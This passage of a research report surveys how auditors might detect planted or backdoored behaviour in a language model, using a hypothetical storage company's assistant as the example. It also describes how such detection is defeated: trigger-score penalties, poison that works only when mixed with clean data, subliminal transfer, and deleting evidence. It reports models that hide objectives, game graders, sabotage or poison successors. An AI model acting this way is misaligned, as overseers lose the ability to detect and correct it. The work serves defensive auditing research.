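Khilar fixed the method before testing it on new triggers. The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model and six in GPT-2 medium. An auditor would still have to work out the rest of the trigger phrase and confirm it by running the model.

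An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar left the first thirteen layers out of the backdoor training, then made harmless-looking changes to them, and the method failed on all 16 such models. Khilar also added a penalty to the training loss to keep the trigger's score low. The method then failed for both triggers at every penalty strength, though the backdoors always worked. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

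The experiments used one artificial task, about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in 12.5 per cent of the training examples. The largest model tested had half a billion parameters, and the assistant is 16 times that size. Like SELECT, the method requires the base model, which the storage company may not have released.

Khilar also found that resetting every scanned weight to its original value left the backdoor working 97 per cent of the time. The method can therefore find a trace of the trigger without locating the part of the model that produces the behaviour.

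### Behaviours without a fixed phrase

Many backdoors don't rely on a fixed phrase. The survey *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists triggers based on writing style, sentence structure and logical conditions. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods, and some of these have no single trigger string. One kind responds to Gen Z slang, and another criticises Elon Musk whenever he comes up but otherwise behaves normally.

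The backdoor against Musk closely resembles the suspected assistant, but produces criticism instead of praise. It succeeded 55 to 100 per cent of the time across six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues consider it the hardest to detect in their collection, because people who don't already suspect the target won't find it by searching for trigger tokens.

A question about storage is enough to trigger the storage recommendation. The product's name would probably recur in text leaked from the assistant, but it would also recur if the company had honestly trained the assistant on its help pages. Putting the name in front of a question about the capital of France presumably wouldn't change the answer, so the scanner wouldn't flag the name.

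| What sets off the behaviour | What recurs in the planted text | Would the scanner find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | The phrase | Often, if enough of the training data contains it |
| Any of several names for a person | The names, in different forms | Possibly |
| A style of writing | No particular string | Unlikely |
| A topic or company | Ordinary words about it | Unlikely |
| A topic, with the behaviour taught by rewards | Possibly nothing unusual | Unlikely |

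Auditors have a better chance with the second row, because phrases related to a meaning-based trigger can also set off the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the behaviour, up to 97 per cent of the time. In the last row, the company would have used reinforcement learning to reward answers that recommended its storage. Leaked questions might then look ordinary, because the bias would be in the reward.

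Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested how well leaking works when a backdoor has no fixed trigger phrase. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reply with Voldemort quotes whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5 per cent of its training examples contained the trigger. They sampled 512 short texts from the model, and only one, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor.

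Their own method helped pick out the Harry Potter question. They fine-tuned a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for text on which the two models still differed. The question had the second-largest difference of the 512. An auditor could use this method to decide which leaked texts to read first, as long as something relevant has leaked.

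*Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* also compares activations, this time at the first few tokens of a text. The differences pointed to words related to the fine-tuning subject much more often than the baselines did. But mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the effect, so a few hundred planted conversations in a large and varied set might be hard to find this way.

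An auditor who already suspects a topic can do better by writing the start of the user's message, such as "I run a small law firm and need", and having the model continue it. Suppose 3,000 conversations in the fine-tuning set begin in a similar way, including the 300 planted ones. If the model generated these conversations in proportion to their frequency, about 50 of 510 samples would resemble the planted ones, enough for a reader to notice repeated wording.

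### Using leaked text for attribution

The auditor can use leaked text as a candidate set, and it may be closer to the private fine-tuning data than anything on the public web. Scoring a million leaked texts of 512 tokens each on the assistant would take about 17 GPU-hours, or $50 at the prices assumed earlier.

The scores would be hard to interpret, though, because a model already predicts its own text well. Suppose the assistant recommends the company's storage 90 per cent of the time, and w is the log-odds of a recommendation. With a step size of 1, training on a generated answer that recommends the storage would raise w by 0.1, and training on one that doesn't would lower it by 0.9. Nine in ten generated answers recommend it, so the average change is

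0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

In general, when an auditor samples text from a model's unaltered probabilities, the expected gradient is zero, and so is the expected influence score for any query. Individual texts can score above or below zero, but a planted conversation that the assistant has learned thoroughly could score very close to zero.

If the base model is available, the auditor could compute the scores on it instead. A leaked copy of a planted text would still have a large effect on a model that hadn't been trained on that text, as in the earlier example with 1,000 identical conversations.

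Leaked text also comes from the model under suspicion, so it may be a result of the bias rather than its cause. An assistant that had learned from honest reviews to prefer the company's storage would also generate conversations recommending it. Long passages that recur almost word for word in separate samples would be better evidence of a planted file, especially if the base model doesn't produce them.

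Extraction can also supply the missing query when a behaviour depends on a secret phrase the auditor doesn't know. Once the scanner has found a working trigger, the auditor can enter it and use the trigger and the model's response together as the query. In the earlier two-parameter example, this moved the planted conversation from second place to first.

By that point, though, attribution may add little. The auditor can already demonstrate the behaviour with and without the trigger, and may have a leaked copy of a planted example. If the company later handed over its corpus, a text search for the phrase would find the planted documents faster than influence scores would. Attribution would be more useful for behaviours such as the storage recommendation, which have no distinctive phrase to search for.

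No published study appears to have run attribution on text extracted from, or generated by, the model under investigation. Zhang and colleagues come closest in their work on limited access, but their outsider has the full training set. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked generated text, but by differences in activations rather than by influence. Researchers could test the idea on OLMo 2, whose fine-tuning data are public. They could plant several hundred conversations in the data, fine-tune the model, extract text from it, and check whether influence scores identify the leaked copies of those conversations.

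## How much the corpus would reveal about planted behaviour

Access to the training data can make a hidden behaviour much easier to find, because planted examples often describe or demonstrate it openly. But some behaviours come from data with no visible connection to them, and others come from a reward signal or a direct edit to the weights. An auditor could read the whole corpus without finding the cause of these behaviours.

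### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a version of Claude and asked them to find its hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, even when this made its answers worse. For example, the model might add chocolate to a recipe where it didn't belong because it had learned that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

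According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. A fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts. An outsider auditing the cloud-storage company's assistant has the weights but no training data. No team was in that position, so the result doesn't show how much the data mattered.

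Some of the successful techniques seem to need only the weights. One was to have the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to keep its objective secret only when writing as the assistant. Another was to have it continue a text about the assistant's odd behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that these techniques revealed relevant information in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples in the original game. At the higher rate, an auditor reading 30 samples would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one that was revealing. But both techniques failed almost completely on Sheshadri and colleagues' own version of the model.

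The teams also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features people can try to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Marks and colleagues had trained theirs on the documents used to instil the hidden objective, so an auditor without the data couldn't have built it. Using a standard public autoencoder instead, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that activated when the model exploited a grader's bias. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an outsider might not have recognised its significance.

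The best evidence on searching the data comes from a later version of the game, in which AI agents replaced the human teams. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. The researchers had used the game to develop the agents, so these rates may not carry over to other models. They concluded that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. An auditor without the data would therefore have lacked one of the two most useful kinds of tool, and possibly part of the other.

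*AuditBench* gives a rough idea of what an investigator can do without training data. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI investigator gets ten guesses at each model's behaviour. The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the audited model to continue. Most of the improvement came on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models trained on example conversations were harder to audit, and the suspected assistant would belong to this group if the company had planted conversations.

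An auditor may not need the data if the model doesn't hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a researcher to identify which of five models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours by reading automated test conversations. None of the sabotaging models had learned to conceal what they were doing.

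Blind games like these can't give reliable detection rates. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, explains that a team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer, and that studies usually have very few teams. A better test of the corpus's value would give many AI agents the same model and weights, but only half of them the training data.

### Reading the training data

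Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning models with a secret loyalty to a politician exposed almost nothing. An AI monitor that read 100 sampled training conversations did much better. Of the conversations it rated most concerning, 5 of 7 were poisoned when poison made up 12.5 per cent of the training data, and 1 of 3 when it made up 3.125 per cent.

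These samples are tiny, but they allow a rough estimate for the storage company's fine-tuning set. In three tests, the third at 6.25 per cent, the monitor gave its top rating to 9 poisoned conversations and 6 ordinary ones. The samples would have contained about 22 poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor caught roughly 40 per cent of them and wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the ordinary ones. At those rates, a monitor reading all 3.8 million of the company's conversations would flag about 120 of the 300 planted ones and some 80,000 ordinary ones.

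An auditor who already suspected the storage recommendation could search the file for relevant conversations before running the monitor. In the earlier example, 3,000 conversations began with a small law firm asking about storage, including the 300 planted ones. If the auditor ran the monitor on only those 3,000, it would flag the same 120 planted conversations and about 60 ordinary ones. A person could check all of these roughly 180 conversations in a day.

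The real figures could easily be worse, because Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations encouraged extreme acts such as political violence, which should be easy for a monitor to flag, while a conversation recommending cloud storage looks like ordinary advice. The auditor would probably learn more by looking for near-identical conversations than by having a monitor rate each one. Lamerton and Roger also warn that people may be able to craft training data that evades this kind of monitoring entirely.

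### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Reading the training data can reveal the source of a behaviour only if the text that caused it is recognisably related to it. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that the text may have no such relation, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything visibly linked to the trait, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The copy also developed a preference for owls.

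Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, followed this design with 30,000 lists for each animal, keeping only whole numbers below 1,000. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on lists from teachers instructed to love an animal named that animal in almost all its answers. Hadley and Gultepe report that Cloud and colleagues had tried and failed to identify the trait from the data alone, both by asking AI judges and by putting the lists in a model's prompt.

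Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the teacher's bias slightly changes which numbers it outputs, through accidental connections inside the network. A student with the same connections can acquire the bias when it learns to produce those numbers. To test this, they added random noise to the weights shared by the teacher and student, which should create more accidental connections. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

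This explanation suggests that the teacher and student need to start from the same model. The evidence in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also pointed that way. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures. When a Pythia teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent did, and their median gain was only 0.8 points. So a shared starting model isn't necessary, but it usually makes the effect much stronger.

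This could happen to the storage company by accident. Suppose it used an older assistant to write fine-tuning examples about spreadsheets, and that assistant already favoured the company's storage. If both assistants came from the same base model, the new one might acquire the preference from text that never mentions storage. Researchers have mostly studied simpler traits, such as favourite animals, so it's unclear how well a commercial preference would transfer.

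An auditor should therefore ask which model wrote any generated data, then test that model, the teacher, for the same bias. The teacher's training data may matter too. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the start, the teacher remained about as biased but passed on substantially less of the bias.

### Can attribution find what reading misses?

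Influence scores don't depend on whether a text looks relevant, so they might identify the responsible number lists. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using three animals for each. They ranked the training data with EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods, split the ranking into ten equal parts, and trained a new student on each part. Their measure of quality was

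(top tenth − bottom tenth) / (all the data − no training),

where each term is how often the resulting model named the target animal. A value of 1 means that the gap between the top and bottom tenths was as large as the whole effect of training, and 0 means that the ranking made no difference.

EK-FAC worked fairly well for ranking individual tokens, with values between 0.25 and 1.30 for all nine combinations of model and animal. It was less reliable for whole lists, where its result was statistically indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine combinations. The simpler methods did worse overall.

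The results also varied within a single model. In a Qwen model, the tenth of tokens that EK-FAC scored highest was enough to reproduce the full preference for dogs, but EK-FAC did much worse for elephants. Weckbecker and colleagues couldn't find a consistent explanation for such differences. In some tests, the tokens with the most negative scores taught the preference about as well as those with the most positive scores, which is another reason for an auditor not to rely on the sign of a score.

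Another method looks for "divergence tokens", the points where teachers with different favourite animals would choose different next tokens. It usually worked better than EK-FAC at the token level, but it requires several alternative teachers, which an auditor is unlikely to have.

Even with a correct ranking, the auditor couldn't tell from reading a high-scoring list of numbers what the model had learned from it or whether anyone had intended that. The auditor could check whether the top-scoring lists came from the same supplier or were generated by the same model, then retrain without any data from that source.

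For this kind of trait, the weights may be more informative than the corpus. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify the trait without the training data, using the student's weight update and directions for words computed from the base model. Hadley and Gultepe found a signal in the training data's gradients, but only when they had biased the teacher by altering its internal activations, not when they had biased it with an instruction.

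### Files that are harmless only on their own

An auditor can also go wrong by testing one part of the training data on its own. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples that have no effect alone can create a backdoor when combined with clean examples. The poisoned examples were number lists from a teacher model instructed to answer in German, each paired with a prompt containing the name Michael. The clean lists came from a model without that instruction, and their prompts used other names or none.

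| Number lists used to train the 8-billion-parameter student | Answers in German when the prompt included "Michael" |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | 0% |
| 30,000 clean | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 72% |

No method that gives each file a fixed score and adds the scores can match these results. To fit the first two rows, both files would need a score of 0, which predicts no German answers when they are combined. If each file's score were the effect of removing it from the mixture, both would score about 72, and their total would be twice the real effect.

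Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. The student tends to link German to the number task, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any sign of German, and this pushes the student to link German to the name. The model predicts that the student will show this share of the teacher's trait when a prompt contains the name:

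L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

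The effect also appeared without a teacher. Clarke and colleagues trained a model to answer with outdated bird names whenever the prompt included "Michael". The model adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1 per cent of its answers to such prompts, and in 71.9 per cent after they added examples of other users getting modern bird names. Apart from an image classifier, they tested only two small language models, and didn't test pretraining.

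Suppose the storage company gave the auditor one suspicious file, and the auditor fine-tuned the base model on that file alone. If the planted behaviour didn't appear, the auditor might wrongly clear the file. Removing the file from the full fine-tuning set and retraining would be a much better test, but it requires the rest of the set. A company that released only selected files could make this test impossible, even if every file was genuine.

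### Behaviour taught by rewards

In a simple version of reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answer y to a prompt x, and training changes the parameters by

Δθ = η r(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x; θ),

where η is the step size and r is the reward.

Suppose the assistant recommends the company's storage in 10 per cent of its answers, and let w be the log-odds of a recommendation. With a step size of 1, the average change in w per answer is 0.09 times the difference between the reward for recommending the product and the reward for not recommending it. The average change is therefore 0.09 if only recommendations earn a reward of 1, −0.09 if only the other answers earn it, and zero if every answer earns the same reward. The prompts and answers could be the same in all three cases.

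The company's text files might therefore contain ordinary questions about storage and nothing that favours its product. Even if the company had saved the assistant's answers, the auditor would need the scores to tell which ones training had encouraged.

A relevant document may still exist in the data used to train the grader. Developers often use preference data for this, and somebody could have planted biased judgements in it. If the grader is a program, the cause could be a single line of its code.

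The rewarded task may also look unrelated to the resulting behaviour. CyberScoop reported in November 2025 that when Anthropic researchers taught Claude to cheat on coding exercises, it also became less honest in other areas. An auditor looking for the source of that dishonesty might search for examples of lying and overlook the coding exercises.

A model can also learn from another model's probabilities. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote continuations of ordinary passages, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers removed any text that mentioned the target animal or related words, but the student still acquired the teacher's preference. The student had written the continuations itself, so the preference came from the teacher's probabilities. Those probabilities might have revealed the bias, because the teacher ranked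 words related to the animal among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did.

Saved records of a reinforcement learning run can help an auditor see when a behaviour emerged. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to search training runs in which models played the strategy game Diplomacy, and found role-playing patterns, malfunctioning outputs and switches between languages. For the storage assistant, the auditor could look for when recommendations became more common, then check what the grader was rewarding at that time.

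### Edited weights and the records an auditor would need

Someone with access to the weights could also change them directly. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists secret edits to the weights alongside tampering with training data and training infrastructure.

Blank and colleagues measured how an instruction to love a particular animal changed a model's internal activations, and averaged the change into a single vector. For many animals, adding this vector to the original model's activations gave the model the preference without the instruction or any further training. This shows that a preference can come from a small internal change with no training document behind it, although they changed the model's activations while it was running, not its weights.

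If somebody had edited the storage assistant this way, the top-ranked text in the full corpus could be an honest review unrelated to the bias. To find the edit, the auditor would need a checkpoint from the end of training to compare with the released weights. A difference wouldn't prove wrongdoing, since developers can have ordinary reasons to modify a model after training, but the company should be able to explain it.

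| Cause of the behaviour | What the training text might show | What else the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Planted conversations | The behaviour itself | Records of who wrote or supplied them |
| Text from a biased model | Nothing related to the behaviour | The model that wrote it, and that model's training data |
| Poison that works only with clean data | Files that seem harmless separately | The complete fine-tuning set and recipe |
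| Another model's probabilities | Ordinary text | The teacher model, or its saved probabilities |
| A reward | Prompts, and perhaps sampled answers | The scores, the grader and the grader's training data |
| A direct edit | Nothing | Checkpoints from before and after, and a log of changes |

The company would also have to keep these records in a form that nobody could secretly alter. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* recommends that AI companies track all their training data in a tamper-proof way and prevent anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights. Without tamper-proof records, someone who planted conversations in the fine-tuning set could delete them before an auditor arrived.

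## Letting outsiders query a corpus that stays private

A developer can let an auditor search its training data without publishing it. The developer could invite the auditor to its offices, run searches on the auditor's behalf, or publish compressed gradients in place of the text. These arrangements reveal less than publishing the data would, but a developer who planted a behaviour could remove the documents that caused it before the search. Researchers have developed several ways to check whether a declared corpus is complete, but they have tested the most practical ones only on models smaller than the cloud-storage company's assistant.

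### Why developers withhold data

Copyright is probably the most pressing reason to keep a corpus private. A pretraining corpus usually contains books, articles and code that the developer doesn't own. Publishing it would distribute copies of those works and give their owners evidence for a lawsuit. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites a district court ruling that allowed data owners to inspect developers' training data for unauthorised use. Letting an auditor read the corpus but not copy it mostly removes the distribution problem. The risk of a lawsuit remains, but regulators have little reason to protect a developer from valid claims.

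Privacy is a better reason not to publish the data, because fine-tuning data can include conversations with real customers, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a few inspectors who are bound to secrecy. Releasing the weights already carries some privacy risk, since people can extract training text from them.

Developers also want to keep their data from competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercial sensitivity as one reason for not publishing training information, and adds that some safety-related information could help malicious actors. But Anthropic offers this as an argument for giving outside evaluators private access, so the concern needn't rule out an audit.

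Secrecy also hinders safety research. Casper and colleagues note that studies of data filtering are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What the auditor learns | What the developer reveals | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Every document, and any score they can afford to compute | The whole corpus, to everyone | Nothing further |
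| On-site access | Any document they have time to read or score | The text, to a few people | The developer's systems |
| Developer runs the queries | The scores or excerpts it returns | Selected results | The developer's calculations |
| Secure enclave | The output of an agreed program | That output | The chip and the program |
| Compressed gradients | A score for each numbered document | Data from which people might recover text | That the gradients came from real documents |

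In every row, the auditor must also trust that the corpus is complete.

### What full publication allows

Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so anyone can score the real documents or retrain without a suspicious file. In 2025 it also released OLMoTrace, which finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. The tool searches several trillion tokens in seconds.

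OLMoTrace finds the longest phrases in an answer that also appear in the corpus, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows documents that contain them. It is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, which takes about 42 steps for 4 trillion positions.

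For the suspected assistant, a text search could work better than influence functions. If the storage recommendation reused a sentence from the 300 planted conversations, the search would find them almost immediately, without a GPU.

A match doesn't measure influence, though, because the search doesn't use the model's gradients. The phrase "encrypts your files automatically" might appear in thousands of manuals that had no effect on the recommendation. The search could also miss a German conversation that praised the product and greatly affected the recommendation, because it shares no phrases with the English answer.

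### Inspection on the developer's premises

On-site access comes closest to publishing the corpus. The auditor could read the conversations, run attribution on the company's computers and follow up on anything suspicious, without taking any text away.

The best precedent is the team of outside evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who began working inside Anthropic in October 2026. The month before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to giving such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which includes helping to assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The six evaluators have company equipment, office space and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR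 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Other companies may follow. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

It isn't clear that any of this access covers the training data. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can "watch models take shape in training", which suggests at least some access to training information. It also says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see. Even employee-like access may not include the data, because companies often restrict sensitive datasets to the employees who work on them. An agreement meant to cover planted behaviour should give evaluators an explicit right to search the pretraining and fine-tuning data.

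Earlier, outside evaluators mostly had access to models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, partly because a misaligned model might try to poison its successor. Access to the successor's training data would give an evaluator a better chance of catching this.

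SE Gyges objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a real check, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A regulator with a legal right of entry would be in a stronger position, especially if the company didn't want to cooperate.

### Letting a program search the text

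If the company won't let an auditor read its data, it could run the auditor's queries itself and return only the results. The auditor can use the weights to recompute the score of any document the company shows them, so the company can't easily misstate those scores. It could still hide other documents.

The company could also tell from the queries what the auditor suspects. The auditor could hide this by mixing the storage questions with several hundred about other products. The company can score many queries in one scan, so the extra ones would take little additional compute.

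Another option is to report how many documents contain a given phrase. This can leak private text, because someone could extend a phrase one character at a time and check which version still matches. They could recover a ten-digit account number this way in at most 100 searches. The company could prevent most of these leaks by reporting only counts of 50 or more, and the 300 planted conversations would still show up if they shared a phrase.

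With a secure enclave, the auditor wouldn't have to trust the company's calculations. An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The chip signs a statement identifying the program inside, so the auditor can check that it is the agreed one. The company then supplies its encrypted corpus, and the program releases only the agreed results, such as scores.

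The auditor would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program's security. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes another way to verify training, cites recent research showing that AI programs in trusted hardware can still be attacked through the chip or its host machine. The enclave also cannot detect whether the company has withheld data.

### Publishing gradients without text

The company could instead publish a compressed gradient, or sketch, for each document. At 65,536 numbers per sketch, the size considered earlier, sketches of the 3.8 million fine-tuning examples would take about 500 gigabytes. The company would also have to publish the projection it used, so the auditor could compress other gradients in the same way.

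The auditor could then compute

score(m) ≈ qᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ g_m,

where g_m is the published sketch of document m and q is the sketch of the query's gradient. K is the curvature matrix in the compressed space, which the auditor could estimate from public text. The result is a ranking of numbered documents that the auditor can't read.

Near-identical conversations should have similar gradient sketches, so the auditor might notice that several hundred high-scoring documents form a tight group. The auditor could then ask to see ten of those documents and check that each text produces its published sketch. Sketches from the base model might work better than sketches from the finished assistant, because a conversation that the assistant has learned thoroughly can have a gradient close to zero.

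Gradients can also leak the text they came from. A language model has a separate row of weights for each token in its input vocabulary. In many models, the only rows with a non-zero gradient are those for tokens in the text, so a full gradient reveals which tokens the text contains. An attacker could then search for an order of those tokens that reproduces the rest of the gradient.

Random projection mixes the rows together but doesn't necessarily remove the information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 512-token text takes up about 1 kilobyte, while its sketch takes up 131 kilobytes. Recovering an unknown text from its sketch would be difficult, but checking a guess is easy. Someone who knew all of a customer's message except a four-digit code could compute sketches for all 10,000 possible codes in about ten minutes on one GPU.

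Adding noise to the sketches would make such guesses less reliable but also make the influence scores less accurate. Alternatively, the company could keep the projection secret and compress the auditor's query gradients itself, but then the auditor could no longer check that a text matched its sketch.

### When the developer leaves documents out

If the company deletes the 300 planted conversations before the auditor arrives, no search of the remaining data can find them, whichever arrangement the two sides have chosen.

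An audit could still catch behaviour planted by someone other than the company. If a contractor wrote the conversations that planted it, the company might not know about them and would have no reason to delete them. A company that did know would need its employees to keep quiet, and might face penalties for a false declaration. These risks might deter some companies from deleting data, but they don't let the auditor verify anything.

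An auditor who has the base model, the declared fine-tuning data and the recipe could check whether that data is complete by fine-tuning the assistant again. One pass through the fine-tuning set would cost roughly $200, about as much as scoring it. If the released assistant favoured the company's storage but none of several retrained versions did, the auditor would have good evidence that the company had left something out of the declared data.

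The missing item could be a reward signal or a direct edit to the weights instead of a document. The company might also evade the test by replacing the deleted conversations with less obvious data, such as number lists generated by a biased model. The test would also be far too expensive for pretraining.

### Proof of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose a check that takes less computation. They define proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In their version, the developer shows the verifier a training transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. They assume the verifier will keep the transcript secret.

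The developer has to prepare before training starts. It runs each document dᵢ through a hash function, H, which turns any file into a short string that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the file. It then combines the results into a random seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand).

Here ∘ joins strings, and s_rand is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data, so changing one character in one document would change both. This makes it very hard to carry out the forging attacks described earlier, in which someone invents a different dataset after training that would lead to the same model.

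The verifier first checks that the seed matches the data, then tests each segment of training between two checkpoints. One test relies on the fact that a model temporarily predicts text better just after training on it. For a document d and checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

Suppose that during one segment the average loss on held-out text falls from 3.25 to 3.20, while the loss on a declared document falls from 3.20 to 3.05. M then rises from 0.05 to 0.15, which suggests that the developer trained on the document in that segment.

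The verifier can also estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. They find the increase in M that 90 per cent of held-out texts exceed, then calculate the percentage of declared texts that fall below it. If 2 per cent do, compared with 10 per cent of held-out texts, the developer skipped at most about a fifth (2/10) of the segment.

If a segment looks suspicious, the verifier can rerun the training for that segment from the previous checkpoint. The reproduction error is the distance between the new and reported checkpoints, divided by the average distance the two runs moved from the previous checkpoint. If both runs moved 100 units and ended 3 units apart, the error is 0.03. Some error is normal because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

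Choi and colleagues tested these checks mainly on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, and also on Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. On GPT-2, the checks could detect that a developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the declared data in a segment. That would be useful if a company claimed to have trained on safety data but hadn't.

The storage company would be telling the opposite lie, having trained on more data than it declared. The memorisation test can't detect this, since the verifier has no copy of the undeclared text. Large additions can still show up as an unusually big change in the weights. Choi and colleagues saw such a jump when they added 50 per cent more web text to one segment, and again when they added 5 per cent more data in the form of code.

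The method's developers acknowledge that it would miss a modest addition of data in a few segments and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. If the storage company had saved 20 checkpoints during fine-tuning, each segment would contain about 190,000 conversations. Hiding all 300 planted conversations in a single segment would enlarge it by only 0.16 per cent.

The method also can't detect small direct edits to the weights, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the developer doesn't know the data in advance.

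The new tests add about 1.3 per cent to training compute if the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data. For the assistant's pretraining, that would be about 6,500 GPU-hours, or $20,000, plus the cost of repeating any suspicious segments.

### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* describes a way to catch smaller additions of undeclared data. A program running alongside training records a fingerprint of the parameters before and after every update, along with a hash of the data. It then repeats randomly chosen updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded changes. The resulting certificate can show that a developer used undeclared data, but it reveals neither that data nor the training method.

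The researchers tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, repeating 1 per cent of the updates. It almost always detected additions of the size used in known poisoning attacks. In the main test on a 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory.

They spread the undeclared data evenly through training, which makes it easier to detect. If the storage company put one planted conversation in each of 300 updates, the chance that random checks would miss all of them is roughly 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If it put them all in three updates, the chance would be about 97 per cent. A verifier could repeat more updates, but that would take more computation.

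The practical version also assumes that the company can't copy or alter the checking program, even though the program runs on the company's own machines. *Training Witnesses* disguises the program's code to make tampering harder. This may be enough for a research leaderboard, but an auditor investigating a company with a strong reason to cheat would probably want better protection.

### Replaying training exactly

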